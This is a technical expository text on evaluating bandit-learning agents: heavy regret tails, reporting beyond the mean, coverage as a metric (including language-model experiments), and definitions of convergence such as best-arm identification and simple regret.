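If expected regret is logarithmic, the probability that regret exceeds $x$ can't fall much more slowly than $1/x$. If it fell like $x^{-0.9}$, the rare bad runs alone would add a multiple of $T^{0.1}$ to the average, which grows faster than $\log T$. Optimized algorithms explore as little as they can, and according to Fan and Glynn this makes the probability fall about as slowly as $1/x$.

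Very large regret usually occurs because the best arm gives low rewards in its first pulls. The agent then stops pulling it and gathers no new evidence to correct the error. This takes only about $\ln T$ unlucky rewards. For a bad arm to look best throughout the run, it would have to give unusually high rewards over a number of pulls proportional to $T$, which is far less likely. Fan and Glynn show that even in runs with very large regret, the observed averages of the worse arms stay close to their true means, so someone inspecting such a run would see nothing odd in the rewards from the arm the agent kept pulling.

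KL-UCB on two arms with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 shows how this produces such a slowly falling tail. Suppose the better arm fails in each of its first $n$ pulls. Its score is then $1 - t^{-1/n}$, which stays below the other arm's 0.4 until about round $(1/0.6)^n$, and the agent will hardly pull the better arm before then. That is round 36 after seven failures and round 1,276 after fourteen. Each additional failure multiplies the length of the agent's absence from the arm by 1.67 and its probability by 0.4, so the chance of an absence longer than $x$ rounds falls like $x^{-1.79}$, where the exponent is $\ln 0.4/\ln 0.6$. Fan and Glynn's general formula gives the same exponent.

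So the tail is lighter with 0/1 rewards than with normal ones, because a single reward can't be worse than 0. With normal rewards there is no such floor. If the two arms have means of 0.6 and 0.4 and the better arm's early rewards average $m$, the exponent for that route to disaster is

$$\left(\frac{0.6-m}{0.4-m}\right)^2.$$

The exponent is 2.25 for $m = 0$, 1.31 for $m = -1$ and 1.04 for $m = -10$. The most likely route is the one with the smallest exponent, so a few terrible rewards are more dangerous than a long series of mediocre ones.

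Small gaps also make the tail heavier. Fan and Glynn simulated KL-UCB on 0/1 bandits in which the worse arm succeeded with probability 0.4. In theory, lowering the better arm's success probability from 0.525 to 0.475 reduces the tail exponent from 1.46 to 1.26. Simulated runs of 3,400 to 10,000 rounds agreed with these predictions, so these effects do not require extremely long runs.

These disasters are still hard to observe in many tests. With arms that succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.4, fourteen pulls of the better arm all fail about once in 370,000 runs. If an experimenter sees disasters much more often than that on such a bandit, they probably come from an agent that explores too little rather than from the unavoidable tail of an optimized one.

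The tail also makes the standard deviation of regret misleading. For bandits with the $1/x$ tail, Fan and Glynn show that the average of $R(T)^p$, for any $p$ above 1, grows at least roughly like $T^{p-1}$. With $p = 2$, this means the true standard deviation grows at least roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, while the mean grows only like $\ln T$. Most of the standard deviation comes from runs so rare that a small sample won't contain any. The standard deviation of twenty ordinary runs may therefore be much too small, and an error bar calculated from it would be too narrow.

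### When the agent is wrong about the noise

An agent that uses the divergence for normal rewards has to assume a variance. Suppose it assumes $\sigma^2$ when the true variance of both arms is $\sigma_0^2$. Fan and Glynn find that, for KL-UCB with two arms, the tail of the regret distribution then falls like $x^{-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$. If the true variance is larger than the agent assumes, $\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$ is below 1, and expected regret grows at least roughly as fast as $T^{1-\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2}$.

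| True variance ÷ assumed variance | Tail exponent | Growth of expected regret, at least roughly | Effect of a horizon ten times as long on this growth term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91 | $T^{0.09}$ | × 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | $T^{0.33}$ | × 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | $T^{0.50}$ | × 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | $T^{0.75}$ | × 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.10 | $T^{0.90}$ | × 7.9 |

Any underestimate of the variance removes the guarantee of logarithmic regret, but only a severe one makes regret nearly linear. An error of 10% produces growth like $T^{0.09}$, which doesn't overtake $\ln T$ until T is close to $10^{18}$, so it matters little in a test of a thousand rounds. The error is serious when an agent assumes a quarter of the true variance, which could easily happen if its designer guessed the noise from a few early rewards.

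Rewards that depend on one another do similar harm, even when the agent knows their variance. Standard bandit algorithms treat rewards as independent. Fan and Glynn consider normal rewards where each one is correlated with the previous reward from the same arm. A positive correlation makes a bad start more dangerous because low rewards tend to come in streaks. If the correlation is 0.5, the tail exponent is at most 1/3, so expected regret grows at least roughly like $T^{2/3}$.

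The same happens with 0/1 rewards. If the best arm succeeds 80% of the time, the second-best arm succeeds 70% of the time, and rewards are independent, KL-UCB has a tail exponent of 1.34. If the best arm instead succeeds with probability 0.85 after a success and 0.6 after a failure, its overall success rate is still 80%, but the exponent drops to 0.76 and expected regret is no longer logarithmic.

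### More exploration for fewer disasters

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. Their modified KL-UCB divides the divergence by $1+b$, for some $b$ above zero, before calculating the scores. For normal rewards this multiplies the bonus by $\sqrt{1+b}$. The agent then needs $1+b$ times as much evidence before it gives up on an arm, and the tail falls at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$. In simulations with normal rewards and 7,000 rounds, values of $b$ from 0 to 0.75 produced tail exponents close to the predicted 1 to 1.75.

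The modification increases expected regret. In the limit, the agent pulls each worse arm $1+b$ times as often, so its expected regret doubles when $b = 1$. Fan and Glynn also prove that no algorithm can get this protection across a whole class of bandits with a smaller increase. The modification also makes the agent more robust to errors in its assumptions. With normal rewards, its expected regret remains logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most $1+b$ times the assumed one.

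By this standard, the UCB agent in the first section is already cautious. For rewards between 0 and 1, a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n(a)}$ corresponds to $b = 3$ in the version for normal rewards with variance 1/4, the largest variance such rewards can have. The agent's tail exponent is therefore at least 4. In exchange, on the hard bandit it pulls each worse arm about $50 \ln T$ times in the limit, roughly four times the Lai–Robbins minimum. Reducing the bonus to get a better average in short tests also weakens this protection.

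A larger $b$ makes disasters rarer, but their probability still falls only as a power of T. An agent is called consistent if its expected regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every fixed bandit. Simchi-Levi and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that the probability of a consistent agent losing an amount proportional to T can't fall exponentially in any power of T. The result applies to UCB and Thompson sampling in their standard forms.

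An agent can avoid this limit if it gives up consistency and aims only for good worst-case regret. For two arms, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replace the usual bonus, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$, with one proportional to $\sqrt{T\ln T}/n$. The new bonus is $\sqrt{T/n}$ times as large, so at first the agent explores much more, alternating between the arms for on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ rounds whatever it observes. But the bonus shrinks faster with each pull, so later the agent exploits more. With a similar bonus for K arms, worst-case expected regret stays within a logarithmic factor of $\sqrt{KT}$, and the chance of a regret above $x$ falls roughly like $e^{-cx/\sqrt{KT}}$ for large $x$, where $c$ is a constant. However, regret on easy bandits now grows like a power of T, although it could have been logarithmic.

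They tested the design on two arms with means of 0.2 and 0.8, normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and 500 rounds. Always pulling the better arm earns 400 on average, and always pulling the worse one earns 100. Over 5,000 runs, standard UCB with its smallest bonus averaged 350. The histogram of total rewards has a distinct cluster around 100, which suggests that about one run in six stuck to the worse arm while the others were nearly perfect. The average would also be 350 if the agent lost about 50 in every run. With the new bonus, UCB averaged 393 at its best setting and had almost no runs near 100.

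Standard UCB with a bonus eight times as large averaged 390, so the two designs have nearly the same average at their best settings. On four arms with means of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best averages were again close, at 371 for the new bonus and 369 for the standard one. But at its largest setting, the new bonus averaged only 310 on the four arms, because the agent explored for too much of a short run.

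Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, worked out the options between these extremes. A designer can choose a power $\beta$ and accept expected regret of order $T^\beta$ on each fixed bandit. If the agent knows the horizon, the chance of a much larger regret can then fall as fast as $e^{-cT^\beta}$, for some constant $c$. Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives logarithmic regret and a heavy tail, while a larger $\beta$ raises the average but makes very large regret less likely.

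An agent may not know the horizon $T$, the number of rounds in the run. It then has to decide how much to explore early on without knowing whether 100 rounds remain or 100,000. On a fixed bandit, the chance of a regret above $x$ can then fall only like $e^{-cx^\beta}$, which is a weaker guarantee than with a known horizon whenever $x$ is much smaller than $T$. Two experiments with the same algorithm can therefore differ in how often runs go badly wrong just because the agent knows the horizon in only one of them.

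### What to report beside the mean

These results suggest that a bandit test should report more than average regret. Suppose an agent plays the hard bandit for 1,000 rounds and has a regret of 20 in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, it never finds the best arm and has a regret of 200. Its expected regret is 29, the same as an agent with a regret of 29 in every run. Many users would prefer the steady agent, particularly if each run stands for a patient or a company that will go through it only once.

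The median is a poor substitute for the mean here, because the unreliable agent, despite its disastrous runs, has a lower median (20) than the steady one (29). Any failure that affects fewer than half of the runs can leave the median almost unchanged. High quantiles are more informative, but only if they are high enough to reach the failed runs. For the unreliable agent, the 90th percentile is still 20, and the 97th is 200.

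A small experiment may also miss the failures altogether. The table shows the probability that no run in a test contains a failure, for different true failure rates.

| True share of failed runs | 20 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | less than 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

With 20 runs, there is a 36% chance that the unreliable agent never fails, and the researcher would then report an average regret of 20 with no visible variation. If there are no failures in N runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/N at the usual 95% confidence level. This upper limit is roughly 14% for 20 runs and 0.3% for 1,000. The problem matters most for language-model agents, because researchers can often do only a few dozen runs, and trained models can combine low average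 regret with occasional very bad runs.

Researchers who can run thousands of simulations should publish a histogram of regret along with the mean, the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the worst run. They should also report the share of runs that lose a large fraction of the maximum, for example more than half of what an agent would lose by never pulling the best arm. With only 20 runs, the 95th percentile is roughly the worst or second-worst run, so it is better to print all 20 values. Researchers should also include the pull counts for the worst runs, which show whether the agent abandoned the best arm early or kept switching among all the arms until the end.

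## What does the number of different actions tried show?

Coverage is the number of arms an agent has pulled at least once, or their share of all K arms. Unlike regret, it can be measured without knowing the arms' mean rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) reports it round by round as an "exploration count". *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) counts how many of 50 actions an agent tries before it has learned people's judgments of how moral the actions are.

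A low count can have two opposite explanations. An agent choosing among 50 headlines may try six, notice that readers prefer short ones, and rightly ignore the long ones. Or it may try six, settle on a mediocre headline, and miss the better ones. The count is six in both cases, but regret stays low in the first and keeps growing in the second.

Both outcomes occur in Austin and colleagues' experiments with language models. Three arms paid 75, 50 and 25 points without noise, and each run had ten rounds. The researchers rescaled regret so that always pulling the best arm gives 0 and always pulling the worst gives 1. In one condition, they correctly named the arms "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". In another, they swapped the first and last names. The table shows results for OLMo, an open model, in a task framed as recommending clothes, and for Google's Gemini 3.1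 Flash Lite with random strings as names. The figures for random choice are calculated.

| | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| Few arms tried | OLMo, correct names: 1.0 arm, regret 0.00 | OLMo, swapped names: 1.0 arm, regret 1.00 |
| Most arms tried | Gemini, random strings: 3.0 arms, regret 0.15 | Random choice: 2.95 arms, regret 0.50 |

Gemini's regret of 0.15 comes from trying every arm once. One pull of the middle arm loses 25 points and one pull of the worst arm loses 50, for a total of 75 out of a possible 500. Random choice also tries nearly every arm but never uses what it finds, which is an extreme case of uniform-like failure.

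With correct names, OLMo beat Gemini by trying only one arm. But it had chosen that arm by its name, and with swapped names it pulled the worst arm in every round of all ten runs. Low coverage with low regret therefore shows that the agent lost little by not exploring, but not that it would detect a wrong assumption. Testing that requires making the assumption false, as Austin and colleagues did by swapping the names. They also tried a prompt that warned OLMo about misleading names and told it to explore. Coverage rose to about 3 in both conditions, while regret rose from 0 to 0.16 with correct names and fell from 1 to 0.25 with swapped ones.

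### The baseline for random choice

A coverage figure needs a baseline, because even an agent that learns nothing will try many arms. If an agent chooses uniformly at random, it misses a given arm in one round with probability $1-1/K$, and in all T rounds with probability $(1-1/K)^T$. Its expected coverage is therefore

$$K\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{T}\right).$$

With 50 arms, a random agent tries about 32 different arms in 50 rounds and 43 in 100. It needs 225 rounds on average to try all 50, because towards the end nearly every pull repeats an earlier one. An agent that tries many more arms than a random agent in the same number of rounds is seeking out untried ones, as UCB does when it tries all 50 in the first 50 rounds. If it tries far fewer, it is favouring arms it has already tried, which may or may not be justified.

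The baseline also shows when coverage is useless as a measure. With five arms and 100 rounds, random choice will almost certainly try every arm, and so will nearly any agent that explores at all.

If only some of the actions are available in each round, it helps to add a second baseline, the number of different actions taken by an agent that knows all the scores and always chooses the best action on offer. Wynn and colleagues offered ten randomly selected actions out of 50 each time. The formula for random choice still holds, since every action has the same chance of selection. The agent that knows all the scores would take about 12 different actions in 50 rounds, because the highest-scoring actions would often be missing.

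### When the arms are unrelated

If the rewards of one arm carry no information about the others, an agent has to try each arm at least once, since any untried arm could be the best. One pull of each is rarely enough, and the Lai–Robbins bound requires the number of pulls of each worse arm to grow like $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. A greedy agent may try all $K$ arms in its first $K$ rounds and then never pull the best one again.

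When several arms tie for best, an agent can try fewer arms and still be sure of trying a best one. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) points out that if A of the K arms are equally good and better than all the rest, any $K-A+1$ arms must include at least one of those A. If ten of 50 arms tie for best, trying 41 is enough to guarantee this. Ten different arms picked at random include a best arm with a probability of about 92%.

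### When there are too many arms to try

Trying every arm becomes wasteful well before the arms outnumber the rounds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) puts the threshold at about $\sqrt{T}$ arms, where $T$ is the number of rounds. That is about 32 arms for 1,000 rounds and 141 for 20,000.

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the arms' means lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent considers only $m$ arms picked at random. Trying each once costs about $m/2$ in regret. The best of the $m$ arms falls short of 1 by about $1/m$, so even an agent that identified it at once would lose about $T/m$ over the run. The sum

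$$\frac{m}{2}+\frac{T}{m}$$

is smallest at $m=\sqrt{2T}$. For 20,000 rounds, that means 200 arms and a regret of about 200. With 20 arms the sum is about 1,000, because the agent will probably miss the very good arms, and with 3,000 arms it is about 1,500, nearly all of it from the first pull of each arm. Bayati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better than a constant times $\sqrt{T}$ in this setting, where regret is an average over bandits with randomly drawn means.

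They then compared algorithms in simulations of 20,000 rounds, with 100 randomly generated bandits for each setting. The table shows the results for 0/1 rewards and success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each column gives average regret divided by the average regret of the greedy agent restricted to 141 random arms.

| Agent | 1,000 arms | 3,000 arms |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 141 random arms | 1 | 1 |
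| Thompson sampling, 141 random arms | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| Greedy, all arms | 3.22 | 9.29 |
| Thompson sampling, all arms | 3.61 | 10.93 |
| UCB, 141 random arms | 6.74 | 7.56 |
| UCB, all arms | 17.47 | 26.85 |

With 3,000 arms, the agent with the lowest regret tried fewer than 5% of them. Judged by coverage alone, it would look worse than the plain greedy agent, which tried every arm and had nine times the regret.

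Greedy agents do well here because many arms are nearly as good as the best. If bad luck makes the agent drop one excellent arm, it will probably find another. For 0/1 rewards, Bayati and colleagues show that an arm with a success probability of at least $1-\delta$, for small $\delta$, has at least a 20% chance that its average reward always stays above $1-2\delta$. Among 1,000 arms with evenly spread means, about 20 have a success probability above 0.98. The chance that all 20 averages drop to 0.96 at some point is about 1%, so the agent almost always has an excellent arm to settle on. This protection disappears when there are few arms. In a contextual version of the test, the greedy agent did much worse with eight arms than with 300.

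Jedor and Louëdec (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, go further and call the greedy rule the best compromise between guarantees, performance and computing cost for many problems, but not all the evidence supports this. In a simulation with 5,000 arms and 10,000 rounds, *Information maximization for a broad variety of multi-armed bandit games* (2025) found that a greedy agent restricted to a random subset settled on a worse arm than an agent that considers how much information each pull would provide. The argument for a subset also depends on good arms being common. If only one of 1,000 arms is good, a random subset of 141 will miss it 86% of the time.

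### When one arm tells about others

In a linear bandit, one kind of structured bandit, an arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of its known features, with weights the agent has to learn. Suppose there are two features. The arms with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have means equal to the two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. An agent that has pulled these two arms often enough can work out the means of 48 others without trying them, so a coverage of two or three may be all it needs.

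A high count can also be misleading in a linear bandit. If an agent tries 20 arms whose second feature is always 0, it learns nothing about $\theta_2$. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) prove in *The End of Optimism?* that an agent that leaves a whole direction unexplored must have linear regret on some bandit. Counting the independent directions among the arms pulled therefore makes more sense than counting the arms.

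Lattimore and Szepesvári also show that an agent may need to keep pulling an arm it already knows to be poor. Their example has three arms and normal noise with variance 1. The true weights are $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0$. With one choice of numbers, the arms are:

| Arm | Features | Mean reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

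The agent pulls arm 1 often and soon knows that $\theta_1$ is about 1. The mean of arm 3 is then $0.99+0.02\,\theta_2$, which is higher than arm 1's only if $\theta_2$ is above 0.5. So the agent must find out whether $\theta_2$ is below 0.5, and it can do this in two ways:

- It can pull arm 3. The gap is only 0.01, so this takes about $2\ln T/0.01^2 = 20{,}000\ln T$ pulls. Each costs 0.01, for a total regret of $200\ln T$.
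- It can pull arm 2, whose mean is $\theta_2$ itself. Telling 0 from 0.5 takes about $2\ln T/0.5^2 = 8\ln T$ pulls. Each costs 1, for a total of $8\ln T$.

Pulling the worst arm adds a hundred times as much regret as pulling arm 3, but it provides 2,500 times as much information about $\theta_2$.

UCB doesn't take advantage of this, because it pulls an arm only while that arm's mean could plausibly be the highest. About $2\ln T$ pulls of arm 2 give strong evidence that $\theta_2$ is below 1, so the agent rules it out as the best arm and stops pulling it. Those pulls don't establish whether $\theta_2$ is below 0.5. The remaining evidence has to come from arm 3, which takes about $15{,}000\ln T$ pulls and brings total regret to about $152\ln T$. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 2,100, compared with 110 for an agent that uses arm 2 as it should.

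Thompson sampling, which here draws plausible weights instead of plausible means, fails for a similar reason. Once it has pulled arm 2 a number of times proportional to $\ln T$, it almost never draws a $\theta_2$ high enough for it to choose that arm again. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that moving arm 3 closer to arm 1 can make UCB-type algorithms worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor, and argue that the same holds for Thompson sampling.

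The result describes very long runs. In this example, UCB needs more than about 180,000 rounds to fit in its pulls of arm 3. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that pulled only arm 3 would have a regret of only 100, while learning properly from arm 2 would incur a regret of about 74. But simulations suggest that the weakness is not purely theoretical. On bandits of this form, *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) found much lower regret for its own algorithms than for linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling.

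With unrelated arms, there is no such reason to return to a poor arm, because its rewards tell the agent only about that arm.

### How often and when

In the linear example, UCB and the better strategy both have a coverage of 3. They differ in how often they pull arm 2, which coverage does not measure.

The same is true of the greedy agents that Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study. These agents pull every arm once and then choose the arm with the highest value of

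$$\frac{S(a)+\alpha}{n(a)+\beta},$$

where $S(a)$ is the number of successes of arm $a$ and $n(a)$ its number of pulls. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ act like imaginary successes and pulls, and setting both to 0 gives the ordinary greedy agent. In the eight-round example from the first section, that agent never returned to the best arm after its first pull failed. With $\alpha=\beta=4$, the failed arm has a score of 4/5 instead of 0. Arm 2's score drops to 7/9 after round 7, so the agent goes back to the best arm in round 8. Both agents have tried all three arms by round 3, and their coverage is identical from then on.

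Zhou and colleagues divide the regret of such agents into regret from early exploration and regret from settling on a worse arm. Larger constants increase the first and sharply reduce the second. Coverage is K whatever the constants, so it can't help a designer choose them.

Pull counts show how often an agent used each arm, but not when. An agent that first tries the best of five arms in round 90 of 100 has the same final coverage as one that tries it in round 5, but has only ten rounds left to benefit. A plot of coverage against rounds shows this delay. In Austin and colleagues' farming task, the language model Qwen3-32B had tried an average of 2.7 of the three arms after three rounds when the arms were named with random strings, but only 1.2 when they had misleading rank labels. After ten rounds, the averages were 3.0 and 2.1. If the curve flattens below K, as it does for some language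 models, the agent has stopped trying new arms, and regret shows whether it stopped too early.

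## When has a learning agent converged?

Coverage shows when an agent stops trying new arms, but not whether it has finished learning. To decide that, a researcher needs a definition of convergence, and the word has four common meanings:

- The agent's choices settle, so from some round on it always pulls the same arm.
- Its reward estimates settle, with each arm's average approaching the true mean.
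- Its average regret per round, $R(T)/T$, goes to zero.
- It identifies the best arm with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

An agent can converge in one of these senses and not in the others.

| Agent | Choices settle | All estimates approach the true means | Regret per round goes to zero | Best arm named with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Yes, sometimes on a worse arm | No | No | No |
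| Epsilon-greedy, fixed $\varepsilon$ | No | Yes | No | No |
| UCB | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal sampling with a stopping rule | No | Closely enough to decide | No | Yes |

UCB never stops pulling the worse arms, but it pulls them less and less often, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

### Naming the best arm with stated confidence

In the fixed-confidence setting, the experimenter chooses a maximum error probability $\delta$, such as 0.05, before the run. The agent pulls arms until it decides to stop, then names the arm it judges best. Its probability of naming a wrong arm must be at most $\delta$ on every bandit of the kind under study. Rewards earned along the way don't count, and the best agent needs the fewest pulls on average.

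Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use an inequality that shows how many pulls this takes. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent pulls every arm $m$ times. The chance that an arm with gap $\Delta$ has an average at least as high as the best arm's is then at most $e^{-m\Delta^2}$. If all $K-1$ worse arms have a gap of at least $\Delta$, the chance that any of them comes out on top is at most $(K-1)e^{-m\Delta^2}$. This falls to $\delta$ when

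$$m = \frac{1}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac{K-1}{\delta}.$$

| Arms | Gap | Allowed error | Pulls of each arm | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (easy bandit) | 0.5 | 5% | 17 | 68 |
| 5 (hard bandit) | 0.2 | 5% | 110 | 550 |
| 5 (hard bandit) | 0.2 | 1% | 150 | 750 |
| 5 (hard bandit) | 0.2 | 0.1% | 208 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5% | 439 | 2,195 |

The number of rounds needed is more sensitive to the gap between the arms' average rewards than to the allowed probability of error. Halving the gap quadruples the number of rounds, while making the allowed probability of error fifty times smaller doesn't quite double it.

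The calculation assumes that the experimenter knows the gap and looks at the averages only once. A real agent isn't told the gap or when to stop, so it has to check the evidence as it goes. It can't run a 5% significance test after every pull, because each test is another chance to be wrong. If the two arms were identical, an agent that did this would eventually declare one of them better in every run.

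A safe method gives each arm an interval around its average with a half-width of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2K\,n(n+1)/\delta\right)}{2n}}$$

after $n$ pulls of that arm. These intervals are wide enough that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, none of them ever misses its arm's true mean. The agent stops when the leading arm's interval lies entirely above all the others. On the hard bandit with $\delta = 0.05$ and equal sampling, this takes about 950 pulls of each arm, or 4,750 rounds.

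Better rules for sampling and stopping exist. In 2016 Aurélien Garivier and Emilie Kaufmann determined the smallest average number of pulls that any fixed-confidence method can achieve. On the hard bandit, with a 5% chance of error, their bound is about 300 rounds. A test with a horizon of 100 is therefore too short for any agent to identify the best arm with that confidence, and researchers can only ask whether the agent is making progress toward doing so.

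If the number of rounds is fixed instead, the agent tries to make its error as small as possible within them. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes an algorithm called Successive Rejects, which divides the run into $K-1$ phases and drops the arm with the lowest average after each. Its error falls exponentially with the number of rounds, at a speed that depends on

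$$H = \sum_{a} \frac{1}{\Delta(a)^2},$$

where the sum covers all the worse arms. In the bandit with success probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the second arm contributes 25 to $H$ and the third only 2.8. Nearly all of the difficulty comes from the closest rival.

### Simple regret

The probability of naming a wrong arm treats all mistakes alike. If two arms succeed with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.59, an agent may name the wrong one 45% of the time, yet the mistake hardly matters. Simple regret takes this into account. If the agent recommends arm $J_T$ after $T$ rounds, its simple regret is

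$$r(T) = \mu^* - \mu(J_T),$$

the gap of the recommended arm. In this example it averages 0.0045. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, expected simple regret can't exceed the probability of naming a wrong arm, a bound that *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) traces to earlier work by Audibert and Bubeck.

Bubeck and colleagues use two kinds of trial to show how simple regret differs from cumulative regret. In a trial for a severe disease, every patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it, so cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company testing several cream formulas cares only about the one it will sell, and it loses nothing if a tester tries a poor one.

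They prove that very low cumulative regret limits how small simple regret can become. Suppose an agent's expected cumulative regret stays below a constant times some function $f(T)$ on every bandit with 0/1 rewards. Take any three or more different success probabilities, all below 1. For at least one way of assigning them to the arms,

$$\mathbb{E}[r(T)] \ge \frac{\Delta_{\min}}{2}\, e^{-D f(T)},$$

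where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap and $D$ is a constant. The theorem has to allow for the order of the arms for the same reason that the Lai–Robbins bound requires consistency: an agent that always picks arm 1 may happen to be right.

The proof uses the fact that an agent with low cumulative regret soon abandons an arm that has only failed. If the agent pulls such an arm only about $f(T)$ times, the best arm can fail on every one of those pulls, with a probability that shrinks exponentially in $f(T)$ but no faster. The same can happen with the worst arm. The agent then cannot tell the best arm from the worst, so its recommendation will be wrong for at least one of the two possible orderings of these arms.

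For UCB, $f(T)$ is $\ln T$, so the lower limit on simple regret is a power of $T$. With equal sampling, cumulative regret grows linearly, but simple regret can fall exponentially. For the hard bandit after 10,000 rounds, Bubeck and colleagues' formulas give an upper limit on simple regret of about $10^{-6}$ for UCB when it recommends the arm it has pulled most. The limit for equal sampling is about $10^{-35}$ when it recommends the arm with the highest average. Doubling the number of rounds divides the first limit by four and lowers the second to about $10^{-70}$.

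No user would notice the difference between such numbers, and Bubeck and colleagues say that their theorem should be read as being about very long runs. In shorter runs, UCB is often the better way to choose an arm, especially from a large set, because it soon concentrates on the few arms that could be best. Their simulations with 20 arms showed this advantage. Low cumulative regret also limits expected simple regret if the agent picks its recommendation at random, in proportion to how often it pulled each arm, because its expected simple regret then equals its expected cumulative regret divided by $T$.

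### Five correct choices in a row

Experimenters often want a single number for how fast an agent learns, such as the round in which it converged. In their experiment on learning moral judgments, Wynn and colleagues counted an agent as converged once it had chosen the best action five times in a row.

The rule is easy to check against an agent that isn't learning. Suppose an agent picks the best arm with the same probability $p$ in every round. To get five correct choices in a row, it must first get four and then one more, and if the last one is wrong it has to start again. The expected wait $E_k$ for $k$ in a row is therefore $(E_{k-1}+1)/p$, which gives

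$$E_5 = \frac1p + \frac1{p^2} + \frac1{p^3} + \frac1{p^4} + \frac1{p^5} = \frac{p^{-5}-1}{1-p}.$$

| Chance of choosing the best arm | Expected wait for five in a row | Expected wait for ten in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3,905 rounds | 12 million rounds |
| 50% | 62 rounds | 2,046 rounds |
| 80% | 10 rounds | 42 rounds |
| 95% | 6 rounds | 13 rounds |

If the test for convergence is five correct choices in a row, an agent that is wrong half the time passes after 62 rounds on average, and within 100 rounds in 81% of runs. On the hard bandit, this agent would keep losing 0.1 per round indefinitely. The test does exclude random choice among five arms, at least in short runs, but it can't separate a mediocre agent from a good one. Requiring ten in a row separates them better. It still takes more than 100 rounds to be reasonably sure that an agent with 50% accuracy will be slow to pass, and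 any fixed streak length becomes too lenient if the run is long enough.

The result also depends on the order of the mistakes. An agent that repeats four correct choices and one wrong one is right 80% of the time but never passes. Requiring a minimum share of correct choices in a sliding window, such as 90% of the last 50 rounds, avoids this problem and gives far fewer false alarms.

Finally, applying the rule requires knowing which arm is best. The experimenter knows this in a simulation, but the agent and the operator of a real news site don't, so they can't use the rule to decide when to stop exploring. Counting any arm chosen five times in a row would remove this requirement, but a greedy agent stuck on a bad arm would then count as converged almost at once.

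### Runs that never converge

Some runs end before the agent meets the chosen convergence rule, and how a researcher treats those runs can decide which agent looks faster. This can happen, for example, if agent A converges in round 20 in 60% of its runs and never in the other 40%, while agent B always converges in round 100.

If the researcher leaves out the failed runs, A takes 20 rounds on average and looks five times as fast as B. If the researcher counts each failed run as having converged in the last round, A's average depends on the horizon. It is 92 rounds with a horizon of 200, which makes A look faster than B, but 412 with a horizon of 1,000, which makes it look slower. The median is 20 in both cases and, as with regret, doesn't show the failures.

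It is clearer to report both the share of runs that converged within the horizon and the typical convergence time among those runs. A plot of the share of runs that have converged by each round shows both. The curve for A would jump to 60% in round 20 and stay there, and the curve for B would jump to 100% in round 100.

Some runs stop for outside reasons, such as a crash or a spent budget. We can treat these runs as medical statisticians treat patients who leave a study, by dividing the number of runs that converge in each round by the number still under observation. This assumes that the interrupted runs would have continued like the rest. It doesn't help with an agent that is permanently stuck, whose expected time to convergence is infinite.

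### Settling on the wrong arm

A greedy agent can get stuck on the worse arm after two pulls. Suppose two arms succeed with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the agent tries each once. The better arm fails and the worse one succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. When that happens, the agent never returns to the better arm, as in the eight-round example in the first section.

The true rate of lock-in is higher than 16%, because the better arm can also succeed at first and have a run of failures later. If its average drops below 0.4, the worse arm's average may stay above it permanently. On the hard bandit, the opening pulls alone lock the greedy agent into a worse arm in about 35% of runs, but 48% of its runs were suffix failures in *Can large language models explore in-context?*. According to the paper, trying each arm several times at the start doesn't remove the problem.

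The paper's statistic, the suffix failure frequency, is the share of runs in which the agent never pulls the best arm from round $t$ to the end, usually with $t$ set to half the horizon. If $t$ were the last round, an agent picking among five arms at random would fail 80% of the time, so setting $t$ too close to the end would overstate how often agents fail.

The opposite problem is a uniform-like failure, in which the agent keeps pulling all arms about equally often and never narrows down. To detect it, the researchers take the share of rounds that went to the least-pulled arm, average it over runs, and multiply by $K$:

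$$K \cdot \mathrm{MinFrac} = K \times \text{average of } \min_a \frac{n_T(a)}{T}.$$

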